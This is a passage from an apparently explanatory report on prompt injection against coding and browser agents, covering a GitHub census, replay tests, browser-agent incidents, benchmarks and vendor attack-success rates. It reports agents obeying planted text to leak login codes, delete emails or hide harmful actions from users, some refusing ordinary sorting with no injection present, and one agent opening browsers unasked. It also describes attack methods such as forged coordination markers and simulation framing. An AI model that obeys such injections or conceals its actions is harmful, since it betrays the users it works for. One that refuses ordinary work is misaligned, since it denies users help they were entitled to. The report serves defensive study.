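The rate of findings among new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 per million in June 2026 to 15.4 per million in September. Almost all of the rise came from projects coordinating their own agents, a category that grew from 1.9 to 10.1 per million. The other three categories together were at about 5 per million in both months, despite a peak in August. There were 15 attacks in June, including the eleven from one account, and 4 in September, which is too few to show a trend.

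The growth in coordination could still help attackers later. Agents on a project called aidevops, for example, divide up work by posting hidden claims in an issue's public thread. After posting, each agent waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim takes the work. The claims are plain text with no signature or password, so anyone who can comment can post an identical one, and an agent that checks only the format will accept it.

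A forged claim might only leave a task undone, but 47 of the markers, in ten projects, recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Forging one of those could let bad code through. Nakibly and Babo did not check whether the software that reads these markers verifies who posted them, so some of the projects may be safe. They found no attack that copied a project's real marker, although outsiders had invented similar notes.

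An agent can prevent this by accepting markers only from the project's own accounts, or by relying on labels that only maintainers can set. Either fix is fairly simple, because GitHub records the author of every comment and the project knows in advance who should be writing to its agents.

### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model received the issue or pull request as an agent would, with a short system prompt suited to the job and four imitation tools. The researchers recorded which tools the model tried to use but executed nothing. They ran each attack once with its HTML comments and once without, and counted it as a success only if the model performed the attacker's action with the comments and not without them.

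Four of the five models never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out eight of the attacks (19 per cent), one of them only in part. Seven of the eight targeted agents that sort issues. Luna followed half of the attempts to forge a verdict but only 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Sorting runs on every new issue, so projects have good reason to choose a cheap, fast model for it. That makes the most vulnerable model in the test a likely choice for the most frequently targeted job.

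The stronger Claude models often resisted by returning no answer, Sonnet in 16 cases and Opus in 22. This blocks the attack but leaves the issue unsorted. Four of Sonnet's refusals and six of Opus's occurred even after the hidden text was gone. Sonnet also pointed out the injection in 24 cases and Haiku in 12, often while completing the legitimate task.

No attack succeeded after the researchers removed the HTML comments. This was nearly certain in advance, because the census had selected attacks hidden in those comments. Still, a filter for HTML comments would have stopped every attack in this collection, as well as removing the text that Guan used against Copilot. It would not stop an injection in a visible title, such as the one in Khan's test on Cline. It would also delete the markers that projects use to coordinate their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only what outsiders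 have hidden.

The replay has other limits. Each model gave a single response, so the researchers could judge a multi-step attack only by its first step. The prompts imitated the targeted projects' workflows but did not reproduce them exactly, and a real workflow may have stronger or weaker defences.

### Comparing rates in the wild

The 2,281 findings amount to 16 per million items. Nakibly and Babo compare this with a study of the open web by Khodayari and colleagues, who found about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or 13 per million. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, while the GitHub census searched for concealment. The web study also found mostly attempts to disrupt AI systems or to protect a site's content from them, whereas two thirds of the GitHub findings are messages from projects to their own agents.

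Another study cited in the census found hidden injections in about 1 per cent of real CVs, more than 600 times the GitHub rate. An applicant who suspects that software will screen a CV has an obvious reason to hide an injection in it, and can tailor the injection to that software. Averages over all of GitHub or the whole web include many items that no agent with access to anything valuable will ever read.

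The GitHub figures are also minimum counts. The census left out visible text, commit messages, code and instruction files, so it would have missed the pull request title used in Comment and Control and the instruction files planted in GitInject. The language models that screened the hidden text may also have missed some attacks. GH Archive recorded only about 2 per cent of new issues by August 2026, and its coverage of comments may be similarly poor.

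The average of one attack in 3.3 million items is a poor guide to an individual project's risk. Gemini CLI's repository received four of the 43 attacks and Microsoft's agent-framework received three, while most projects received none. A well-known project that lets an agent with valuable credentials read strangers' issues should expect some of them to contain attacks.

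## How are browser agents attacked?

A browser agent is a language model that operates a web browser, reading pages, clicking links, filling in forms and moving between tabs to carry out a request such as booking a flight. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with a built-in agent, while Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension. Unlike a coding agent, which works mainly on one project, a browser agent can open any page on the web, and it works inside accounts where the user is already logged in, such as email, a bank or an employer's internal systems.

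The harness may give the model a page as text taken from the page's code, or as a screenshot. Either can contain instructions that a person looking at the page would miss. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, an August 2025 report on the extension's first tests, describes attacks that used form fields invisible to people and text in a page's address and tab title.

### Why the barrier between websites does not help

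Browsers enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site's pages from reading another site's data. Without it, any page open in one tab could read the user's email in another.

The same-origin policy restricts the code on a page, but an attacker who plants text for an agent doesn't need code. The agent opens the inbox with the user's own login, and the browser treats this as an ordinary visit by the account's owner. Once the email is in the model's context, the model can type it into a form on another site. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe the same-origin policy and related protections as "effectively useless" against such attacks. The agent is again a confused deputy, this time with authority over every account open in the browser.

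### Comet and the hidden comment

In July 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib found that the Comet browser sent part of a web page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request. They work for Brave, a browser company building its own agent, so they had a commercial interest in finding faults in a competitor.

Their demonstration used a hidden comment on Reddit, where anyone can post, so the attacker did not need to control the site. The user only pressed Comet's button to summarise the page. Without further approval, the agent then used the user's open Gmail account to obtain a one-time login code for the user's Perplexity account, and posted the code and the user's email address in a public reply. An attacker could have used them to take over the account.

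Perplexity acknowledged the report and released a first fix within two days, but a retest the next day showed the fix was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be closed on 13 August, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Further testing then showed that Perplexity had not fully blocked this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend that a browser check each action the model proposes against the user's request, and ask the user before a sensitive step such as sending an email. They also recommend separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, since an agent summarising a Reddit thread doesn't need to send email. Some harness designs go further and separate planning from reading. According to Kaul Sahib's later post *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

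### Instructions in a screenshot

Comet also lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask a question about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* showed that text too faint for a person to notice could reach the model this way, and the model acted on it as though the user had written it. A filter that cleans a page's text would miss this attack because the words are in the image. Comet's code is not public, so the researchers could not tell whether a separate text-recognition program had extracted the words.

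Another AI browser, Fellou, partly resisted hidden instructions but treated visible ones as trusted input. A user could trigger an attack just by asking it to go to the attacker's page, because Fellou sent the page's content to its model on arrival. Hidden text makes an attack harder for the user to notice, but an attack can succeed without it.

Brave had reported the Fellou flaw on 20 August and the screenshot flaw on 1 October. It published both on 21 October without recording a fix for either, and Willison noted at the time that it was unclear whether the vendors had fixed them. Brave later published an injection flaw in a third browser, Opera Neon, after delaying publication at Opera's request. The researchers concluded from finding similar flaws in three companies' products that the problem affects browser agents as a category.

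### Atlas, and the cases of 2026

Users began posting attacks on Atlas soon after its release in October 2025. Fortune (2025) described one in which a button on a web page, when clicked by the agent, replaced the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link, which the user might later paste without noticing. The attack did not require planted instructions, since clicking buttons is part of the agent's normal work. Atlas already had a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" to keep the user watching the agent on sensitive sites. Logged-out mode would protect the user's accounts from a hijacked agent, but it would not stop the clipboard attack.

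In June 2026 the security firm LayerX published a technique called BioShocking, which presents a request for private data as part of a game. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools tested leaked data and that most vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of that month. The six included Atlas and Comet, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). The test doesn't show how often the attack succeeds, but it suggests that Atlas was still open to a fairly simple deception after eight months of work on it.

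A malicious browser extension can also take control of an agent. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* described research in which one extension hijacked the AI features of five products, including Claude. Some demonstrations could reach files, sensors and browser data. The user has to install the extension first, so this attack is more like a malicious plugin than a hostile web page.

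### Starting to obey and completing the attack

WASP, a 2025 benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, tests web agents on working copies of GitLab and Reddit, where the attacker can post text as an ordinary user but can't change the site itself. Agents began to follow the attacker's planted instructions in 16 to 86 per cent of cases and completed the attacker's goal in 0 to 17 per cent. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites the first range as WASP's attack success rates.

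Much of the gap arose because the agents were not capable enough to finish the attacker's task, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". This protection disappears as agents improve, since an agent that can reliably complete long tasks for its user can also complete them for an attacker. The higher range is therefore the better guide to the risk from future agents, although the lower range better estimates the harm those older agents would have done.

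VPI-Bench, another 2025 benchmark, tests attacks whose instructions are visible on the page the agent sees. It has 306 cases on versions of five widely used platforms. On some platforms the attacks deceived browser agents up to 100 per cent of the time, and agents that control a whole computer up to 51 per cent. Defensive instructions in the system prompt helped only a little. Both benchmarks tested models that are now well out of date.

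### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI tries to find new attacks on Atlas before outsiders do. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained to write injections against the browser agent. The model is trained by reinforcement learning, so it learns from its successes and failures. It can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the draft and tries again, often several times, before producing a final version. Access to the agent's full reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see it.

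This method found attacks that led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The length of the attacks also suggests that, by late 2025, agents' incompetence was already giving less protection than it had in WASP.

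OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks, gave the retrained model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. It published no success rates from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to stay logged out when a task doesn't need their accounts, to read confirmation requests carefully and to avoid giving the agent broad instructions, such as to deal with all their email.

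### Anthropic's measured rates

Anthropic has published success rates for attacks on its browser agent since the pilot. The tests became harder over time, so the rates in different rows are not directly comparable.

| Date | Test | Model | No added safeguards (%) | With safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6 | 11.2 |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
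| August 2026 | Stronger attacks by professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| August 2026 | The same attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8 | 0 |
| September 2026 | 110 environments, 10 attempts in each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64 | 0 |

In the pilot, one successful attack was an email that said messages should be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. The pilot's safeguards, which included better system prompts and a block on some high-risk types of website, roughly halved the success rate of attacks. In November, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 against an attacker that combined many techniques already known to work. The pilot's safeguards reduced this attacker's success rate only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent, while newer safeguards reduced it to 1.4 per cent.

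In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that the strongest safeguards from the previous November reduced the success rate of the new attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 17.6 to 16.7 per cent. This was the second time that Anthropic's safeguards had worked well against the attacks of their day but done very little against the next set. The low rates for recent models may also depend partly on the attacks used to measure them.

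Recent models are more resistant, though. No attack from Anthropic's original test succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the added safeguards, so Anthropic retired that test. Opus 5 without safeguards resisted the stronger attacks much better than Opus 4.5 did with its safeguards. The current safeguards use probes to look for injections in the pages the model reads, and a classifier to compare each action with the user's request before the action runs. With both in place, the stronger attacks succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and never against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic published these results without a figure for how often the safeguards block legitimate actions.

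Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives more detailed results from September. The agent was certain to encounter the attack in each environment, and a program checked whether the injection succeeded.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards (%) | Environments breached, no safeguards (of 110) | Environments breached, with safeguards (of 110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28 | 2 | 0 |
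| Opus 5 | 2.09 | 7 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64 | 10 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 6.04 | 18 | 1 |

More capable models are not necessarily more resistant to attack. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 did best, although Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as its most capable model. This is partly because Fable 5.1 hands the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a filter detects a possible cybersecurity or biology risk. Opus 4.8 took over in only 11 per cent of attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1. About one in six attempts succeeded when there was a handover, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when there was not. The attacks that set off the filter may have been unusually strong, but the handover seems to have increased the risk from prompt injection.

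Finding no breaches in 110 environments is a good result, but at 95 per cent confidence, the true share of such environments that would be breached could still be up to 2.7 per cent. The attacks were also written against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused, whereas a determined attacker could experiment on the current model and its safeguards. Anthropic itself warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

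A test of agents that control a whole computer through its screen did use an adaptive attacker. Gray Swan, a security company, optimised its attack tool against the 14 test scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. Two of the 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, each in a different scenario. Adding probes did not lower that number. Against Opus 5, the attacks' success rate was 0.18 per cent when the model reasoned before acting and 3.57 per cent when it did not.

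These rates are far lower than those for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that a single attack through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. These last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test may have used the same scenarios. If so, the improvement over seven months was large, though Fable 5.1 still failed at least once in two scenarios.

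### Where browser and coding agents overlap

A coding agent that looks up a library's documentation online can load the same hostile page as a browser agent. If it only downloads the page as text, it doesn't gain access to the user's logged-in accounts.

Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome inside Claude Code, which lets the coding agent control the user's own browser. One session can therefore combine the terminal with the user's web accounts. A planted instruction in a web page could lead to a command on the developer's machine, and one in a README could lead to an action in a company's internal dashboard. Someone who reviews the terminal and browser permissions separately may find both reasonable and miss this risk.

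A coding agent may use a browser even if the developer didn't plan to give it one. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) described asking Claude Code to find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar. He left the computer for a few minutes and came back to see the agent open a window in his regular Firefox browser and go to the faulty part of the program. It later opened Safari too, though he hadn't told it to use any browser automation. Nothing harmful happened, but an agent that can run commands can start other programs on the machine, so leaving out the browser tool doesn't reliably keep it out of the browser.

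## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

A single injection attempt now rarely succeeds against the most resistant models, but published success rates depend heavily on who attacks, how often they try and what counts as success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

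The security company Gray Swan ran the three-week competition with a prize pool of $40,000. The models tested date from 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer ones since. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its own models did best. Participants could not see the models' names, so they could not deliberately favour one company's models, but the scenarios could still have suited some models better than others.

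### What the attackers had to do

The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that control a computer through its screen. Each scenario placed the model partway through a conversation with a user. Participants wrote text for one fixed spot in an email, file, web page or other outside source. Many coding scenarios used copies of real open-source projects and transcripts from real coding tools.

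The attacker's goal always resembled the agent's legitimate work. For example, an agent fixing a bug might have to insert a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to get in. The agent's final reply also had to hide the attack from the user. Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because users tend to read only that reply, not the long record of tool calls.

A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks. Seven used only the program, so an attack there could apparently count as a success even if the reply revealed it. The other two used only the language model.

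Counting only attacks that stayed hidden lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply concealed the action in about 53 per cent of those cases. Opus 4.5 concealed the harmful action in about 24 per cent of the cases where it took it. The headline rates therefore understate how often the agents did something harmful, since admitting to having sent a password to a stranger does not undo the harm.

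Participants could also read the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted only about 68,000 of their attempts, and 12.8 per cent of those succeeded. The published rates are the number of successes divided by all attempts, including those never submitted.

### Results by setting and model

Attacks succeeded 2.51 per cent of the time against coding agents, 3.13 per cent against agents that control a computer and 4.82 per cent against agents that use tools. Because there were so many attempts, the margin of error on each figure is less than 0.2 percentage points.

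These results cover 37 scenarios, excluding four from a trial round. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest rate because its realistic transcripts resembled the models' safety training. If so, attacks might succeed more often than average in unusual coding tasks. Tool use was not the weakest setting for every model. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.1 per cent of the time in computer use and 0.6 per cent in tool use. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 16.2 per cent in computer use and 8.9 per cent in tool use.

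In the same study, models that scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3). With only 13 models, the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a mild positive one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi.

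Within the Claude family, resistance did rise with capability. Attacks succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0 per cent against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. That fits Anthropic's later browser tests, in which Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than the more capable Fable 5.1.

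### Attacks that work on other models

To see whether attacks work across models, the researchers tried 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models and two others. Opus 4.5 followed 2.5 per cent of them, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 53 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, followed 16 per cent.

Attacks transferred widely from resistant models to others, but seldom from vulnerable models to resistant ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks written for a weak one will learn very little about its resistance.

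Some attacks also worked on different tasks with hardly any changes. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. Together, they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

The most successful of the 27 strategies the researchers identified was adding invented reasoning, which worked in 4.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.2 per cent overall. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' findings on role confusion. However, most of the models ran with their own reasoning switched off, so the strategy may work differently when a model reasons before it acts.

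### Neither a deployment risk nor a safe ceiling

The competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action the agent had to take, whereas a stranger planting text in a code library would have to guess both. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off their additional filters. Reasoning may make models more resistant, since 30 per cent of the transferred attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35 per cent without.

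The competition measured only how often attacks succeed, but the risk to a project also depends on how often its agent encounters one. Every attempt in the competition exposed the agent to an attack, whereas most text in ordinary use is harmless. Nakibly and Babo found only about one hidden attack per 3.3 million items on GitHub.

In other respects the competition made attacks harder. The agent had a single turn, which could include several tool calls, and the attacker couldn't respond to what it did or build up an attack over several exchanges. The average also includes beginners' attempts, although a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A determined expert might do much better.

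Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. That seems too strong, because successes against every model were still accumulating at a roughly steady pace. More time or better attackers would probably have exposed more weaknesses, including in scenarios where nobody had yet succeeded.

### What repetition does to a low rate

An attack success rate of 0.5 per cent gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ, would be 39 per cent after 100 attempts, about 50 per cent after 138 and 99 per cent after 1,000. An attacker who can open issues or publish packages automatically could make that many attempts with little effort, though many similar issues would be easier to notice.

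Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and the other 24 scenarios were impossible, the success rate per attempt in the 13 vulnerable scenarios would be about 1.4 per cent, which gives a 76 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Averaged over all 37 scenarios, the chance would be 27 per cent after 100 attempts and could never exceed 35 per cent, however many attempts the attacker made.

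In a Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Measured success (%) | Expected if attempts were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38 |
| 100 | 63 | 99 |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the risk for a hundred. Still, 63 per cent is a high chance of success, especially against a model that resisted attacks better than its rivals. The rate reached 92 per cent against some of those rivals.

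However, attackers can become more successful as they learn. In the competition, successes against several models rose more steeply once participants had found a method worth reusing. Chance also affects whether an attack works. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed the second time, so an attacker may gain something by repeating an attack that has failed.

Successful attacks can also come in clusters, which an average success rate doesn't show. If a thousand developers use the same model and open the same poisoned file, their outcomes aren't independent. The attack may harm most of them on the same day or almost none, depending on how often the model follows that particular text.

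### AgentDojo, and why fixed tests age

Many papers on prompt injection report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates services such as email and banking. Each security test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's text appears in the output of a tool. A program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved the goal. Both checks are necessary because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

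AgentDojo lets researchers compare models and defences under the same conditions and add their own attacks. But it doesn't cover coding agents or require an attack to stay hidden. Neither do seven other benchmarks that Dziemian and colleagues compare with their own. AgentDojo also missed most of the attacks that worked on GitHub in the GitInject tests.

Any fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as models improve, because developers can train against published attacks or similar ones while attackers keep changing their methods. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have broken defences with reported attack success rates of zero.

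Models can quickly become so resistant to a benchmark's attacks that it can hardly show whether the next model is better. On Gray Swan's older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, a single attempt succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only 0.1 per cent of the time by April 2026, and the rate was still near zero after 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results. Anthropic used a new benchmark for part of its assessment of Sonnet 5 that June.

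Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. They have published only 95 of the successful attacks, all against Qwen, so it is harder for developers to train on the rest. However, each participating company received the attacks on its own models. If a company trained on them, its later models could do well on similar attacks without being equally resistant to other kinds.

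New scenarios keep a test difficult, but they make its rounds hard to compare. If the attack success rate halves from one round to the next, the models may have improved or the new scenarios may have been harder for attackers. Researchers could separate the two effects by running some older models again in each round.

### Results for newer models

AI companies publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. Anthropic's cards include tests by Gray Swan. The rates below come from reports by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder.

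| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09 |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5 |
| Fable 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.6 |
| Opus 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.0 |

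Newer models did better than older ones when tested the same way. Adaptive attacks on coding succeeded about a fifth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as its most robust model so far on that benchmark.

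Comparisons between tests are much less reliable. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack in February, while some succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8. A harder test is a more likely explanation than a weaker model, but these results aren't enough to confirm it. Similarly, the 2.0 per cent rate for Opus 5 can't be compared directly with the 0.5 per cent rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition. The Opus 5 rate is for an attacker who gets 15 attempts and uses a selected set of attacks, while the Opus 4.5 rate is an average over single attempts of varying quality.

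Results from one kind of agent may not apply to another either. Opus 4.6 resisted all the attacks in the coding tests but often failed in the browser tests, where it worked through a graphical interface. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios but followed some on the general benchmark. A team choosing a model for a coding agent should therefore look for results from coding tests and check which permissions and safeguards the vendor used.

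OpenAI's results point to a similar difference between channels. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which matters most for coding agents. OpenAI claims that the newer GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the model will resist a polite, plausible instruction in a README.

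All of these rates are for models that already have successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its latest pair on 9 November. The trend in the earlier results suggests that newer models will be harder to attack, but some newer models had higher rates in Anthropic's browser tests, so this isn't guaranteed.

### How the user's request changes the risk

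*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied the user's request and kept the attacker's text the same, whereas most tests do the reverse. The study planted a script in 20 real software projects and measured how often the coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.4, ran it. When run, the script sent data to a server that stood in for the attacker's. The agent could run any command without asking for approval.

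The script was ordinary malicious code, so this was not strictly prompt injection. A user who asks an agent to run a project's tests is in effect asking it to run whatever code those tests contain.

The researchers made 1,920 runs, covering four tasks, four ways of wording the request and three sets of additional instructions. They varied how openly the project's files showed the malicious command. The choice of task had by far the largest effect:

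| Task | Script sent data (%) | Agent warned the user (%) | Task completed without data loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5 | 9.4 | 34.9 |
| Set up the project | 24.9 | 34.9 | 50.0 |
| Add a feature | 14.8 | 1.5 | 36.7 |
| Fix a bug | 8.6 | 1.3 | 44.7 |

The attack succeeded about five times as often when the agent ran the tests as when it fixed a bug. An agent can often fix a bug without running the poisoned test file. The low warning rates on bug-fix and feature tasks suggest that agents on those tasks mostly avoided the script by chance.

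The difference between running tests and setting up a project is harder to explain by chance. Zhu and colleagues found that, in runs without additional instructions where the agent had read the poisoned file, the attack succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the task was to run the tests and 26 per cent when it was to set up the project. They infer that agents treat setup files as something to inspect and test files as something to run. But the script was in a different kind of file for each task, so the file itself may account for part of the difference.

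To find realistic wordings, the researchers collected 635 requests to coding agents from social media and grouped them into 15 styles. They chose the three styles whose results in a preliminary test differed most from those of a plain request, and had a language model rewrite each task in those styles.

| Wording of the request | Script sent data (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25.8 | 62.3 |
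| Chatty and vague | 21.1 | 58.0 |
| Very short and incomplete | 20.5 | 54.7 |
| Vague, with typing errors | 26.5 | 61.4 |

Only the very short requests differed significantly from the plain ones, and the evidence for that is fairly weak (*p* = 0.036). Zhu and colleagues tested three styles selected for their differences, which makes a chance result more likely. They also treated the runs as independent, although all came from the same 20 projects.

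The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the effect. One is that a short request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and discover the script. The other is that the agent does less work and stops before it reaches the script. The second fits the data better. In one matched pair of runs, the agent made 52 tool calls after the plain request and 37 after the short one. Short requests didn't lead to more warnings, and the agent completed fewer tasks. It completed 40.5 per cent of tasks without data loss after short requests, against 42.5 per cent after plain ones, so there is no good reason to shorten requests for security.

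Explicit security rules did not prevent the attacks either. When the researchers added such rules to a set of ordinary skills, the agent warned the user in 14.8 per cent of runs, compared with 10.5 per cent without additional instructions. The attack succeeded about 22 per cent of the time in both cases. Zhu and colleagues found that the warning often came after the script had started.

Without additional instructions, the attack succeeded in 22.6 per cent of runs with GPT-5.4 in Codex, but only 7.7 per cent with the same model in OpenCode. OpenCode also completed fewer tasks than Codex, which may partly explain its lower rate. The rate for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was 6.6 per cent. However, the researchers' records show no completed tasks in 610 Claude Code runs, which suggests a fault in the runs or the scoring, so the low rate is poor evidence that Claude Code is safer.

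## Can models be trained to rank instructions by their source?

Vendors train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of text sources that determines which instruction to follow when two conflict. The training works fairly well. The best models now follow the ranking in more than nine out of ten fixed tests, including tests with instructions planted in tool output. But many models do much worse, persistent attackers still get through, and the ranking can't help when outside text is labelled as coming from a trusted source.

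### The hierarchy of 2024

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, because a line from a web page could have as much authority as the system prompt. The paper proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier output, and tool output last.

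A model that ignored all lower-ranked instructions would be useless, so the researchers made two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they had a language model write a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split the parts across different levels. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To cover web browsing, they trained a second model to plant misleading instructions in search results, and used the original answer, from before the instructions were added, as the correct one.

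Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source improved its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt by 63 per cent. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Training worked much better than explaining the ranking in a system message. However, the trained model refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

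Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as hostile during training. Yet their paper gives a website's "click here" link to a match score as an example of an instruction a model may follow. A coding agent trained this way might ignore a README that tells contributors to run the tests. The researchers left this problem for later work.

### Today's published rules

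OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, now has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*). He, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *When Context Gets Root* that tool output has no authority by default. They describe Anthropic's ordering as related but explicitly non-strict, so a higher rank alone doesn't settle every conflict.

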